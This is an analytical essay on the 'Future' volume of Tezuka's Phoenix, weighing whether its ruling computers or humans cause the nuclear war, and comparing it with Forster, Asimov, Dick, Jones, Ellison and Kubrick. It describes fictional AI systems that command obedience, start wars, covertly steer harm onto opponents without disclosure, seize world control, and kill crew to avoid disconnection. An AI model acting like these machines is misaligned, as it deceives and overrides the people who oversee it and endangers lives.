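
The plot of the first half supports Badman, since the computers start the war. Crandol's *Phoenix* also counts the disadvantages of government by machine among the ideas Tezuka makes simple enough for a child to follow.

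Distrust of the Other explains the extermination of the Moopies very well, but it explains the war less well because no reviewer describes anyone in Yamato who fears or hates Lengud. This reading therefore has to treat the computers as instruments of human distrust, even though nobody gives Hallelujah instructions. The builders may have passed their own suspicions on to the computers, but the reviews don't mention the builders.

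Human beings could have started a nuclear war without computers, as the leaders do in Tezuka's earlier *The Future World*. According to Publishers Weekly, wars had already ruined the Earth's surface before *Future* begins. So the five cities might not have been safe under human rulers either.

In Badman's reading, people also deserve a good deal of the blame. He objects both to the technology and to "humans blindly following its orders". Rock is his main example.

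But disobedience sets off the war, which complicates any reading of *Future* as a lesson against obedience. If Masato had killed Tamami when Rock told him to, there would have been no escape and no quarrel over it. His refusal is the only humane decision an official makes in the first half of the book, and it leads to the end of mankind within about a hundred pages.

This doesn't make Masato responsible. If a witness reports a murder and the murderer's friends start shooting, the report set off the shooting, but the gunmen are to blame. The peace that Masato disturbed was also less valuable than it looked, because it could last only until something else divided the two computers, and keeping it that week would have required Tamami's death. Tezuka's sympathies are clear enough, since the Phoenix chooses the man who disobeyed to watch over the Earth.

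### What the Phoenix condemns

The Phoenix told Dr. Saruta that civilization was a disease and that somebody would come to save the Earth. After the war, it spoke to Masato of a "mistaken course." Neither of these verdicts on mankind mentions a computer in the words that Godart and Badman report.

All five cities are still standing when the Phoenix speaks to Saruta, so the war can't be its reason for condemning mankind. It seems to regard the war as a late symptom. The computers, as the most advanced things civilization has made, are presumably part of the disease, but the Phoenix doesn't single them out. Godart summarizes the plot without mentioning them, writing only that a nuclear war "erupts" between the cities. That is a serious omission from a plot summary, but it shows that a scholar can explain the Phoenix's whole argument without Hallelujah.

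Godart names greed as the human fault behind the disease. He writes that in both *Metropolis*, Tezuka's 1949 manga, and *Phoenix*, greed drives the growth of civilization and separates people from nature. Wrong Every Time also finds the fault in people, but greed is a different vice from distrust and has little to do with the quarrel over the fugitives.

*Metropolis* also contains an early version of the theory behind the verdict. In it, Dr. Bell explains that the same development that makes some species successful also drives them extinct. He says mammoths became too advanced and died out, and he wonders whether humans, who conquered the land with brain power, will also become "too advanced" and wipe themselves out with their science.

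Godart found almost the same theory in the work of Oka Asajirō (1866–1944), the best-selling biologist in prewar Japan. Oka argued that every dominant form of life has a feature that helps it at first, then overdevelops and kills it. In humans, he thought, those features were free hands and intelligence, which together produce technology. Godart has no proof that Tezuka read Oka, but thinks Tezuka had probably heard of him.

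If Tezuka had this theory in mind, the electronic brain illustrates it very literally. Human intelligence has outgrown the human body and sits in a machine that governs the city. Hallelujah would then be to mankind roughly what an overgrown tusk is to a mammoth, though Godart doesn't make this comparison. The machine does the killing, as Badman says, but the fault lies with the species that built it.

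But the theory leaves little room for blame. Nobody chooses the course of evolution, and a mammoth isn't to blame for its tusks. Yet at the end the Phoenix hopes that man will realize his mistake and use life correctly, which only makes sense if he can choose to. Tezuka seems to want both a law of nature that dooms civilizations and a warning that people could heed, and he doesn't explain how they fit together.

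### Masato's experiments and the slugs

Masato spends much of the second half trying to end his loneliness, but his attempts to make robots and life forms fail. Saruta had already failed in a similar way with his test-tube animals, which Badman sums up as "again technology fails".

These failures support a broader version of Badman's reading, in which the error is trying to control life through technology. Hallelujah tries to control a city down to what its people wear, and Saruta and Masato try to manufacture living things. Life returns only when Masato stops designing it and leaves it to evolution.

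The people of Yamato live sealed in their city, much as Saruta's creatures live in their glass tubes. According to the official Tezuka page on the *Future* part of *Phoenix*, Saruta's dome stands for the Earth, with life enclosed inside it. So Tezuka can't be objecting to enclosure itself, because the Earth also keeps its creatures alive inside a thin shell, though without anyone deciding which of them may live.

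The slugs come next, and their civilization also destroys itself. Badman calls them a detour and doesn't say how this happens, and Godart leaves them out.

The slugs probably destroyed themselves without computers, since Badman mentions none among them. His summary of the slugs is short and could have left one out, but he writes at length about the computers that destroyed mankind, and a second set of ruling machines would have been hard to overlook.

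If the slugs had no ruling computer like Hallelujah, their fall refutes the claim that civilizations perish *because* they hand control to machines. Handing over control could still be one of the ways a civilization can perish. Even if the slugs did have a Hallelujah, the case against machines would hardly be stronger, because two unrelated species would then have built the same kind of ruler. That would suggest that the trouble starts with intelligent life and its cities.

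The slugs are also a problem for Wrong Every Time, which blames defects in human nature such as tribalism, indolence, and a desperation for personal glory. Slugs are very different from humans, so any flaw that explains both extinctions has to be one that both species can have. A theory like Oka's fits better than a list of human vices, though not perfectly, because he thought free hands mattered as well as intelligence, and slugs start out without hands.

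Tezuka used a similar pattern in *Apollo's Song* (1970). *El discurso ambiental en Osamu Tezuka* (Martí Escayol, 2011) describes how mankind loses its power over the Earth through pollution and is replaced by the synthians, a race of sexless clones who are immortal because they copy themselves. Although they are artificial, the synthians make the ordinary human mistake of exploiting nature until nothing is left of it, and even slice off the top of Mount Fuji to use the space. Martí Escayol still finds hope in the story, because the surviving humans have learned from their errors and the synthians could do the same.

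### Robita and Hallelujah

*Future* also has a sympathetic machine, Robita, one of the robots in Saruta's dome. Tezuka told Robita's history only later, in *Resurrection* (1970–71). According to the official Tezuka page on that story, a doctor brings Leona back to life in 2482 after a traffic accident. Leona then sees human beings as ugly, inorganic lumps, but sees Chihiro, a metal office robot, as a beautiful woman. The two fall in love and run away to marry. At the end, another doctor combines their minds in a single robot, Robita, which the page calls "a robot with feelings".

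The couple's flight resembles Masato and Tamami's. In both stories, a human falls in love with something that society doesn't count as a person, and the two run away together.

Robita is therefore good evidence that Tezuka didn't condemn artificial minds as such. Robita may be likeable because half of its mind came from a human being, but the other half, Chihiro, was a machine from the start. Chihiro should have had no emotions, yet began to have feelings for Leona before the two minds merged. According to the official page, even robots take part in rebirth in this story, so Tezuka puts them on the same footing as other living things.

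The dates weaken this evidence slightly. Readers of *COM* in 1968 met Robita without knowing any of this, because *Resurrection* didn't begin until two years after *Future* ended. Tezuka may have thought harder about robots in the meantime, but he had been drawing a heroic one since the early 1950s. Tanioka (2023), in *共同参画社会の先駆者* (roughly, "A Pioneer of the Participatory Society"), counts robots among the living beings in Tezuka's work and points to the end of *Astro Boy*, where the robot flies into an unstable sun to save mankind. Tanioka thinks Tezuka's ideal creature doesn't hesitate to sacrifice itself for others. Astro meets that standard, but Hallelujah, which won't back down in an argument, does not.

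The two machines differ in character and in position. Robita has no city to rule, no officials and no missiles. We can imagine them changing places to tell which difference matters more.

If Hallelujah were in Saruta's dome, it could still believe that all Moopies must die and tell Saruta so. But he could ignore it, and it would pose no danger to mankind.

If Robita ruled Yamato, it would probably be kinder than Hallelujah, and might well let Masato keep Tamami. But a ruler with feelings can still make mistakes. If the people of Yamato believed Robita couldn't make them, a quarrel with Lengud could harden just as it did under Hallelujah. Affection might even make the quarrel worse, since a ruler who loved its city would be quick to see threats to it.

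The change of ruler would save some lives, so the machine's character matters. But the danger to the whole city comes mainly from the ruler's authority, which a human can also hold. Queen Himiko in *Dawn* has no computer, yet she uses all her forces to seize immortality and, as Flickside recounts, leaves many people dead. Mankind survives her mainly because she has no nuclear weapons.

Martí Escayol applies the historian Melvin Kranzberg's first law of technology, that technology is neither good nor bad, but not neutral either, to atomic energy in Tezuka's work. In *Metropolis*, the same radioactive metal makes animals grow to monstrous size and helps to create an artificial human being. Likewise, a computer that can run a city isn't evil, but once it exists, people can be tempted to let it govern them.

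When Masato calls himself and Rock machines, he means that they are cold-hearted. By that standard, Robita is hardly a machine at all.

### Scholars on rebirth and pessimism

Godart reads the end of *Future* as a mixture of Buddhism, evolutionary theory and vitalism, the belief that life is a separate force rather than a product of physics and chemistry. The Phoenix's vision of life inside every particle resembles the Buddhist Kegon sutra's teaching that the smallest thing contains the whole.

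The ideas of the Buddhist philosopher Inoue Enryō (1858–1919) are even closer to *Future*. He described a living universe from which souls emerge and to which they return at death, much as a person goes back to his home town. He also thought that evolution runs in a circle, with progress followed by decline. Godart knows of no evidence that Tezuka had read Inoue, and attributes the similarity to the popularity of such ideas in Japan since around 1900.

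If Enryō was right, the war was a catastrophe for mankind but not for life as a whole, because the people of the five cities still exist in some form. Masato finds Tamami again inside the Phoenix, ages after her death, and other lives may have returned to the same source.

Tanioka warns against treating Tezuka as simply a Buddhist. He finds Shinto animism, the belief that spirits inhabit everything in nature, at the centre of Tezuka's outlook, with Buddhist rebirth and a Christian idea of forgiveness added to it. He also thinks that rebirth in Tezuka belongs to bloodlines and not to individual souls. This fits much of *Phoenix*, where one Saruta follows another over the centuries, but it doesn't fit *Future*. The war and its aftermath leave only Masato, who has no children, so no human bloodline connects the old mankind to the new one. Godart's account works better here, because if the same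 people do return, it can't be by descent.

In Tanioka's view, Tezuka thought people were weak and should be forgiven as long as they regretted what they did and tried to improve. This idea of forgiveness helps in deciding whom to blame. Masato regrets what he did and tries to improve when he weeps in front of Tamami. A computer that supposedly never errs can do neither, because it has nothing to regret or improve, and the people who believe in it have no reason to regret obeying it.

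Tanioka sees more pessimism than optimism in Tezuka's view of life and fate. A 2011 essay by the historian Ada Palmer, listed among her writings in *Anime & Manga*, has a bleaker title: "All Life is Genocide: the Philosophical Pessimism of Osamu Tezuka". Taken literally, the title makes killing part of life itself. It would then apply to the slugs too, and the computers would differ from earlier killers only in having better weapons. That reading would be hard to reconcile with the Phoenix's view that life is healthy and civilization is the disease.

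Mark MacWilliams's *Revisioning Japanese Religiosity* (*Japanese Religions*, 1999) discusses *Phoenix*. Its subjects in the catalogue include history-writing, mythology and the Shinto sun goddess Amaterasu, which relate more to the stories of ancient Japan than to Hallelujah.

### Does the ending weaken the warning?

The cycle weakens the warning by making the disaster seem less final, since life comes back, and unavoidable, since every earlier mankind has gone wrong too. A reader who accepts both ideas has little reason to worry about who controls the missiles.

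Flickside doesn't see this as a fault. It compares the ending with Nietzsche's eternal recurrence and finds it "oddly comforting", because the long view takes in everything life has to offer, good and bad. The book can make a reader feel that way, and Tezuka may well have wanted it to. But comfort is an odd response to a warning. The comparison with Nietzsche also fits poorly, because in his version the same events return in the same order, so the Phoenix's hope that things will go differently would be false.

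Badman finds the hope in the words "this time". The rounds don't have to be identical, and each new mankind gets another chance. If each round had a 1 percent chance of avoiding the mistake (an invented number), the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, over 100 rounds, and more than 99 percent over 500. The Phoenix, which lives forever, has good reason to be hopeful. But the people in any one round would still have a 99 percent chance of ending like Yamato, and another round's success a few billion years later would do little to help them.

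If the closing pages lead back into *Dawn*, matters are even worse, because readers who finish the book already know how "this time" turns out.

Godart's account suggests a different defence. After 1945, he writes, Japanese thinkers attached the older belief in a universal life force to a message of peace, and this was the main point of Tezuka's project. On this view, the cycle is a reason for respecting life rather than for resignation. If every creature is part of one life, killing the Moopies or bombing Lengud is a kind of self-harm. The war is wrong even if life recovers from it, just as it's wrong to injure someone who will heal.

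This preserves the moral judgment, but a warning also has to be useful to the people who hear it. Because Tezuka never finished the series, its stories don't reach the present, and his readers live in the one period he didn't draw. He could doom the people of Yamato and still hope that his readers would behave differently. As Badman points out, *Future* doesn't explain what the correct use of life would be, though he thinks many of the other volumes try to.

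## What in Tezuka's life and in 1960s Japan led to this story?

Much of *Future* goes back to Tezuka's earlier life and work. He lived through the bombing of Osaka as a teenager and drew his first nuclear war in 1951. The ruling computers are a newer idea, and there is much less evidence about where it came from. Several things in the Japan of 1967 could have suggested it, but none of the critics and reviewers quotes Tezuka on why he let machines decide on the war.

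### The watchtower

In September 1944, when Tezuka was fifteen, classes stopped and he and his classmates had to work in an army arsenal in Osaka. According to Yuki Tanaka's *War and Peace in the Art of Tezuka Osamu*, he often got into trouble there for drawing comics. As punishment, he had to climb the watchtower in the factory yard, look out for American B-29 bombers and give the warning if he saw them.

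American bombers attacked Osaka repeatedly between March and August 1945. In the first raid they dropped 70,000 incendiary bombs in three hours and killed 3,000 civilians. The raids together probably killed more than 10,000. Tezuka later described being on the tower during a raid. A bomb hit the roof two metres below him and, he heard afterwards, killed everyone who had run into the shelter underneath. He tumbled down screaming, with fire all around him, and walked to the bank of the Yodogawa river, where he saw heaps of bodies so broken that they no longer looked human.

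This account comes from Tezuka himself, who retold it in an autobiographical manga, *The Paper Fortress* (1974). Tanaka infers that the experience left him with a deep mistrust of politicians and military leaders and a fear of what people could do with science. Tezuka's 1950s comics make that very plausible. But Tanaka doesn't discuss *Phoenix*, so the link from the watchtower to *Future* is a further inference.

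In a conversation with the artist Tadanori Yokoo, which Tanaka summarizes, Tezuka recalled that he had felt almost dead during the war and that the sense of revival when it ended was indescribable. He had found tremendous energy in drawing manga ever since. Tezuka gets through the nuclear war in *Future* quickly and spends half the book on how life comes back. If his wartime experience in Osaka shaped the story, it may have shaped the second half at least as much as the first.

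### The nuclear manga of the 1950s

*Nextworld* (1951), which Tanaka calls *The Future World*, is the closest of Tezuka's early works to *Future*. Its two great powers, the Star Nation and the Uran Union, parody the United States and the Soviet Union. Their atomic tests produce the Fumoon, a new kind of human with a superior mind. A scientist, Dr. Yamadano, warns the world about them, but nobody listens, according to the official summary, *Next World*. The Fumoon know that a mass of poisonous gas is approaching, so they leave the Earth in flying saucers with 50,000 species of animals and 500 docile humans.

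The two powers meanwhile go to war. When their leaders make peace, they embrace and cheer for mankind as the gas comes down on them. The gas turns into harmless oxygen just in time. According to Tanaka, Tezuka chose this ending because he didn't want to end with the tragedy of mankind.

Tezuka used much of this again in *Future*. The critic Fusanosuke Natsume, whom Tanaka cites, points out that the conflict between the powers in *Nextworld* consists of many stories about individual people, and in *Future* the war likewise grows out of one couple's escape. Both works also set a war between states inside a much larger story that makes the war look petty. In *Future*, however, nothing saves the five cities at the last moment.

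Two other early works help explain the nuclear weapons of Yamato. In *Point X in the Pacific* (1953), a power called Cosmopolitan develops an "oxygen bomb", and a former thief and his son destroy it before the government can test it. In *The Age of the Deluge* (1955), Japan itself has a secret nuclear arsenal near the North Pole. The arsenal explodes by accident, leaving a third of the country under water.

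Tanaka stresses that this second plot was unusual. Most Japanese films and comics about the bomb, from *Godzilla* to *Barefoot Gen*, showed the Japanese as victims of nuclear weapons, while Tezuka imagined them as owners. Yamato, his Japanese city with nuclear weapons, continues that idea.

### Hope and fear in Astro Boy

The hero of *Astro Boy* is called Atom in Japanese, which suggests that Tezuka did not simply fear atomic science. In one of his explanations of the name, he recalled that a hydrogen bomb test on Christmas Island had made him wish that people could use such science for peaceful purposes, so he planned a story about a country that did.

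He can't have remembered this correctly. In a chapter of *Fissures. Nuclear Post-War Japan*, edited by Jawinski and Richter (2024), Akihiro Yamamoto checks the dates. The character's first series, *Ambassador Atom*, ended in March 1952, before the first American hydrogen bomb test in November 1952 and the British tests on Christmas Island, which began in 1957. Yamamoto suggests that Tezuka had read press reports predicting a test, such as one in the newspaper *Asahi Shinbun* in March 1951. Tanaka cites an autobiography in which Tezuka says he thought of the word while the publisher was pressing him for a title. The two accounts are compatible, but the mistake is a reason to be cautious about anything Tezuka said about his motives years later.

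The robot didn't clearly run on nuclear power at first. Tanaka says Tezuka never adopted the idea of a small reactor inside the body. But Yamamoto, following the critic Minato Kawamura, cites the April 1956 issue, which specifies a "super-small nuclear engine". A dated issue is better evidence than a general statement, so Tanaka is probably wrong.

Yamamoto shows that the early stories contain a good deal of nuclear fear. In one from 1953, a faulty repair makes the robot so powerful that anyone who touches him will die of radiation. In another from that year, prisoners dig uranium in a secret mine and die after about five years. In a March 1956 story about the peaceful use of nuclear energy, engineers try to use it to clear the Japanese Alps for farmland, and they wake Mount Fuji.

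A July 1954 story by Tezuka followed a real accident that March, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, and its crew of 23. In Tezuka's version, Astro Boy has asked for a heart that can feel fear, so that he can be like a human for two days. While he has it, he finds a drifting ship full of animals that scientists had used in a bomb test. The animals ask him to save others from the next test, but he is too frightened to go. After the two days, he gets his old heart back, rescues the others, and concludes that he doesn't need fear.

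In this story a machine's lack of fear makes it a better rescuer than a frightened person would be. *Future* makes the opposite case, at least about machines in charge of cities, because a ruler with nuclear weapons ought to be afraid of using them.

According to Yamamoto, the darker side of nuclear energy gradually disappeared from *Astro Boy* from the 1960s onward. He attributes this to a change in the public mood and to the creators' need to stay within what adults considered suitable for children. Tezuka had more freedom in the experimental magazine *COM*. This may be partly why he could kill off mankind in *Future* while his most famous series was becoming more cheerful, though Yamamoto doesn't make the comparison.

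### What changes when computers decide

The leaders in *Nextworld* are fools, but they can see what they have done, and they stop fighting when almost everything is gone. A reader can easily imagine better leaders stopping sooner. The weapon in *Point X in the Pacific* is within reach of an old man and his son. In both stories, people control the weapons, and others can try to persuade or obstruct them.

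Yamamoto finds a similar assumption in a *Frankenstein* story in *Astro Boy* from 1952–53, where a villain uses a runaway robot to commit crimes until Astro Boy defeats it and turns it good. The underlying idea, which Yamamoto calls modern but naive, is that science and technology are good or evil depending on how people use them. Mitsuteru Yokoyama's rival robot manga, *Gigantor*, takes this idea further. Its robot obeys whoever controls it, as Tanaka notes, so it can change from hero to villain at any time.

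Taking away the controls solves the problem when the wrong person has them, but not with Hallelujah, because nobody has its controls.

Astro Boy also thinks for himself, but when robots rebel against humans, he often can't decide whose side to take. Writing about *Nextworld*, Tanaka mainly argues that Tezuka didn't believe in absolute justice. A writer with that view would naturally criticize a ruler that people consider infallible.

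The change weakens the satire. Readers in 1951 could recognize real governments in the two leaders who hug each other under the poison gas, and be angry at those governments. In 1968 no computer governed a country, so a reader who was angry with Hallelujah had nobody in particular to blame.

### Japan in December 1967

On 11 December 1967, Prime Minister Eisaku Satō told parliament that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. People soon called these the three non-nuclear principles. No critic connects them with *Future*, which began the same month. Satō's statement can hardly have prompted the story, because Tezuka must have drawn the first instalment earlier. But the war comes about halfway through the book, so it presumably appeared in the spring of 1968, when his readers would have known the principles.

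Yamato looks like a Japan that had rejected the principles, although the real Japan also relied on nuclear weapons, those of the United States. Early in 1968 Satō listed this reliance as part of his nuclear policy. China had tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967.

American protection worked by deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening intolerable damage in return. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, set out this policy in a September 1967 speech. Deterrence depends on each side caring more about its own survival than about winning. The computers in *Future* evidently don't, or they misjudge what a war will do to them.

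Computers were already used in air defence. From 1958, the American SAGE system used them to combine radar reports, show operators where aircraft were going and help guide fighters towards them, although officers still decided what to attack. Japan was installing a similar system, BADGE, in the late 1960s. Tezuka's job on the watchtower had been to spot bombers in time to raise the alarm, and within about twenty years computers were doing much of that work.

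Computers were connected with war before SAGE. In *技術と戦争* ("Technology and War", 2010), the historian Chigusa Kita describes how the American armed forces needed calculations for shells, codes and training faster than existing methods could supply them. The digital computer was one answer to this need. Whirlwind, which the US Navy commissioned for a flight simulator, had to respond instantly and took up an entire building at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. SAGE later built on Whirlwind's design. The Navy also wanted a computer to track ballistic missiles, but the machine it got, RAYDAC, was too slow.

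Ordinary Japanese institutions were buying computers too. The Meteorological Agency began using one for weather forecasts in 1959, the national railways for seat reservations in 1960, and Mitsui Bank for customer accounts in 1965. These machines only calculated and kept records, so Tezuka had to extrapolate a long way to imagine Hallelujah, a computer that decides whom an official can love.

### A growing distrust of science

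*Future* also appeared as many people were losing faith in science. Tetsu Hiroshige, a historian of science whom Kita quotes, wrote in 1973 that the Vietnam War, student revolts and environmental damage had spread a fundamental doubt about modern science and technology by the end of the 1960s. He thought this doubt differed from older hostility to science because it was also an attack on economic growth and the way states organized research.

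In his farewell address of January 1961, US President Eisenhower warned about the "military-industrial complex", the close alliance between the armed forces and the arms industry. He also warned that a scientific and technological elite could take control of public policy. In Tezuka's story, machines have that control instead, though there is no evidence that he had the speech in mind.

Senator J. William Fulbright discussed the subject again in December 1967. In Kita's summary, he denied that arms dealers had conspired to create the complex. He said that industry had responded to military demand, and that a great many Americans with no particular liking for war now lived on military spending. He mainly criticized the universities, which he said should have been a counterweight but had joined in because they wanted research money. This resembles Yamato, where the regime also depends on people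 who simply do their jobs.

The dates don't suggest that Tezuka was following this debate, however. In an American collection on the subject published in 1970, Kita counts eighteen articles from 1969 and only three each from 1967 and 1968, excluding new contributions. *Future* ended in September 1968, before the peak. Tezuka had also been warning since *Metropolis* in 1949 that mankind might destroy itself with overdeveloped science, though more readers may have agreed with him in the mood of the late 1960s.

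The Vietnam War itself is a more likely influence. Tanaka has no doubt that Tezuka was imagining the Vietnamese under American bombs when he drew his comics about the Asia-Pacific War in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Tanaka doesn't say how he knows this, but Tezuka had survived B-29 raids and very likely saw the similarity. In a 1987 story, Tezuka sent Astro Boy back to 1969 to stop B-52s from bombing Vietnam.

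### What Tezuka said about science

Tezuka's remarks about science fit *Future* well. In *【本と名言365】手塚治虫*, a column for the magazine *Casa Brutus*, Keiko Kamijo quotes him as saying that however powerful science becomes, people are badly mistaken if they think they can become like gods, and that they remain foolish living creatures. According to Kamijo, he also considered human life equal to that of animals and plants, and said he kept drawing this idea under different themes.

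The remark is about people, and it applies most directly to Saruta and Masato, who try to create life and fail. Tezuka doesn't mention computers in it, but it can extend to Hallelujah, since a city that builds a machine and treats it as infallible has tried to make a god. The remark also fits awkwardly with Tanaka's description of Tezuka as a humanist, because someone who puts people on the same level as plants can still hate war but won't regard the end of mankind as the end of everything that matters.

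Other people's descriptions of the chapter are easy to mistake for Tezuka's own. The phrase "the pitfalls of technology" comes from Viz's promotional text, which Green (2002) reproduces in *More Tezuka From Viz*. The official Tezuka page on *Phoenix* says *Future* is about the destiny of human civilization and the secret of life. Neither text quotes Tezuka. According to Publishers Weekly's *Phoenix*, Viz's 2002 edition includes an interview with Tezuka and a brief statement by him, but the reviewer doesn't report what he says in them.

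## Was the story early, and did it influence anyone?

Science fiction writers had been imagining governments run by machines for decades by December 1967, so *Future* came late to that idea. An American novel had set one ruling computer against another seven years earlier. Tezuka's rarer idea was to have rival states, each with a computer that its people obey, and to have those computers start a nuclear war against each other. He was probably early in doing this in manga.

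Influence is much harder to show. Several Japanese artists later drew governing computers, and one named his after a Tezuka robot, but that robot was Astro Boy, who comes from a different series.

### Other people's ruling machines

Most of the stories to compare with *Future* are famous, but two are less well known. The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, who won the Nobel Prize in 1970, wrote *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966) under the pen name Olof Johannesson. It is a history of the world told from the far future, apparently by a computer. Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) is about a supercomputer called Vulcan 3. Kanjing He (2025), in *AI panopticon surveillance and dystopian worldmaking in Philip K. Dick's Vulcan's Hammer*, reads Vulcan 3 as a living, conscious being that acts for itself.

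| Story | What the machines control | What goes wrong | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| E. M. Forster, "The Machine Stops" (1909) | Air, food, light and communication for people in underground cells | The Machine wears out, and so does the equipment that repairs it | Complain to a committee, or go up to the surface and risk death |
| Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | The economies of the world's four regions | Very little, though small errors cause alarm | Disobey, which the Machines allow for |
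| Philip K. Dick, *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) | World policy | Two computers fight, using people as pawns | Hide information from the computer, rebel, and destroy it |
| Hannes Alfvén, *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966) | Administration and most work | The computer network collapses and most people die | Very little, once the computers can maintain themselves |
| D. F. Jones, *Colossus* (1966) | American and Soviet nuclear missiles | The two computers link up and take over the world | Plot sabotage, which fails |
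| Harlan Ellison, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | The conduct of a world war | A computer kills everyone except five people, whom it tortures | Kill one another to end the pain |
| Osamu Tezuka, *Future* (1967–68) | Law and private life in the cities, and apparently the weapons | Two computers quarrel, and the five cities destroy one another | Refuse an order and run away |

Forster's setting is the closest to Yamato. His people live underground and believe that the surface will kill them. When a young man named Kuno goes up without a permit, the authorities threaten him with "Homelessness", which means leaving him on the surface to die. A committee has also refused his request to become a father, much as Hallelujah decides whom Rock may love. Although these people think they have outgrown religion, they end up praying to the Machine.

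But in Forster's story the committees judge Kuno, and the Machine only keeps everyone alive until it breaks down. By then nobody understands the whole of it well enough to repair it. A good engineer might have saved these people, but Yamato needed somebody with the authority to overrule its computer, since as far as anyone can tell Hallelujah was in working order when it went to war.

Alfvén's book has more in common with the second half of *Future* than with the first. His chapters on the origin of life, biological evolution and the origin of man lead up to the computer, which he presents as the next stage after us, with a faster and more complex nervous system than ours. Tezuka also fits his computers into a history of life, but as a dead end, after which evolution has to start again in the sea.

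Dick's novel is the strongest evidence against any claim that Tezuka invented the war between computers. Vulcan 3 sets policy for a world government but depends on one official for its information. On the advice of Vulcan 2, the older computer that Vulcan 3 replaced, he withholds news of a growing rebellion. Vulcan 3 infers from the gaps that someone is hiding information, builds flying weapons, and attacks Vulcan 2, which turns out to have started the rebellion. Dick had therefore already written about two ruling computers at war, with people dying for both. But his computers are an old machine and its successor under one government, and people survive to destroy the winner.

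### Why Asimov's Machines don't quarrel

Asimov divides the world into four regions and gives each a Machine that plans its economy. Wars have ended. In 2052, however, the World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, notices that the Machines seem to be making mistakes. There is too much steel, and a canal in Mexico is two months behind schedule. He asks the robot psychologist Susan Calvin what has gone wrong.

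Calvin finds that the people who lost their positions because of the setbacks belong to a movement opposed to the Machines. The Machines had expected them to disobey instructions, allowed for it in their calculations, and steered the damage towards them. In Asimov's stories, the First Law forbids robots to harm a human being. Calvin concludes that the Machines have extended it to humanity as a whole, so they may hurt a few people slightly to protect everyone. They don't explain this to anybody because it would hurt people's pride.

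The four Machines can divide the world among themselves without fighting because they all serve the same people. If a gain for one region would do greater harm to another, both regions' Machines have the same reason to prevent it. Hallelujah and Lengud's computer each have their own city, and no reviewer mentions either having a duty to people outside it.

If Tezuka's computers had obeyed Asimov's law, they could hardly have bombed five cities over two fugitives. Masato would presumably have lost his post, like Byerley's opponents, and might never have learned why. Tamami would have been no safer, because the law protects human beings and she isn't one.

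Asimov's peace also rests on a belief very like Yamato's doctrine of infallibility. When the canal is late, Calvin looks for the Machine's purpose instead of concluding that it made a mistake. She would presumably find a purpose for a real mistake too, since it would look exactly the same to her. In the story she is right, because Asimov's Machines deserve her trust. Byerley finds the situation horrible and Calvin finds it wonderful, but neither can do anything about it. Tezuka's cities trust their computers in the same way, but those computers don't deserve it.

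### Why Jones's computers join forces

The President in *Colossus* hands control of the American missiles to a computer because it can't panic or lose its temper. The computer then discovers that the Soviet Union has built one too, called Guardian. The two computers ask to be connected, exchange mathematics, and are soon far ahead of any human scientist. When the two governments become frightened and cut the connection, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. By the end, Colossus speaks for both machines and rules the world. It promises to end war and expects people to grow fond of it.

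Badman interprets Lengud as a Russian city. If that is right, Jones and Tezuka start from nearly the same position, with a computer on each side of a frontier and nuclear weapons available, but their plots then go in opposite directions.

Colossus and Guardian have the same job, preventing an attack, and they do it better together. They also share a threat, since their builders keep trying to disconnect or disarm them. Hallelujah's own officials obey it even when they hate their orders, so it has no reason to look for an ally against them.

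Colossus gets its power from the missiles, so it can learn from Guardian without becoming weaker, but Hallelujah probably can't learn from Lengud without losing authority, because that authority rests on never being wrong.

Cutting the line between the computers would make sense in Jones's story but not in Tezuka's. Jones's governments act too late to keep their computers apart, while Yamato and Lengud might have survived if their computers had been able to reach an agreement.

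Ellison's story begins like Tezuka's and continues like Jones's. China, Russia and the United States have each built a computer to run a war too complicated for generals. The computers become conscious and link into a single machine, which kills everyone except five people. It hates its makers and has kept these five alive to torture them for more than a century. The narrator, Ted, frees the other four by killing them or getting them killed. The computer then remakes his body so that he can never harm himself, and he lives on alone.

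Ted, in Ellison's story, closely resembles Masato, another last man who can't die and whose body changes beyond recognition. The story appeared in an American magazine in March 1967, nine months before *Future* began. It has five survivors and *Future* has five cities, but that is probably a coincidence. Nothing shows that Tezuka had read Ellison's story, and he didn't need to. Since 1954 he had been drawing a bird whose blood makes people immortal, and the misery of living forever follows easily from that.

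The closest match for the quarrel itself is Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which reached cinemas in April 1968, while *Future* was still running. The spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, belongs to a series that has supposedly never made a mistake. HAL predicts that a part of the antenna will fail, but the astronauts find nothing wrong with the part, and an identical computer on Earth reports that HAL is in error. HAL blames human error. As in *Future*, two supposedly infallible computers have contradicted each other, but here the astronauts sensibly conclude that theirs may be faulty and that they should perhaps disconnect it. HAL kills all but one of the crew, and the survivor disconnects it.

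Kubrick and Tezuka probably did not take the basic idea from each other, since Kubrick had finished his film and Tezuka was already months into his story. Both seem to have noticed the same weakness in a machine's reputation for never being wrong.

### Early in the world, in Japan, or in manga?

Some readers find much of *Future* familiar. In *Osamu Tezuka's PHOENIX*, a review of the English edition, McDonald praises the almost breathtaking number of "classic science fiction elements", and begins his list with a civilization at the end of time and a decadent humanity. The review is weak evidence that these elements were already classic in 1967, since thirty-odd years of later films and books had helped to make them so. But the dates above show that people had been reading about sealed cities, worshipped machines and computers that run the world before Tezuka started drawing Yamato.

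Tezuka could have known some of these books. Asimov's robot stories, for example, had been available in Japanese for several years. But no critic or reviewer quotes him on any of these books.

Some of the story's ideas had also appeared earlier in Japanese fiction. In Kōbō Abe's novel *Inter Ice Age 4*, serialized in 1958 and 1959, the Soviet Union has a machine that forecasts the future, and Japan builds one as well. The Japanese authorities are nervous about using theirs for politics, and the scientist in charge tries it on private individuals instead. The machine ends up containing a copy of his own mind, which knows the future and judges him unfit to live in it. Abe's machine doesn't govern a country, but his novel featured rival national computers and a computer's verdict on a man's life almost ten years before Hallelujah.

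Tezuka's story nevertheless came before the best-known Japanese novel about quiet rule by computers, Shin'ichi Hoshi's *Koe no ami* ("Net of Voices", 1970). Hoshi's computers learn everyone's secrets over the telephone and use them to keep people calm and obedient. They don't need someone like Rock to enforce their decisions, and most people never notice that computers rule them.

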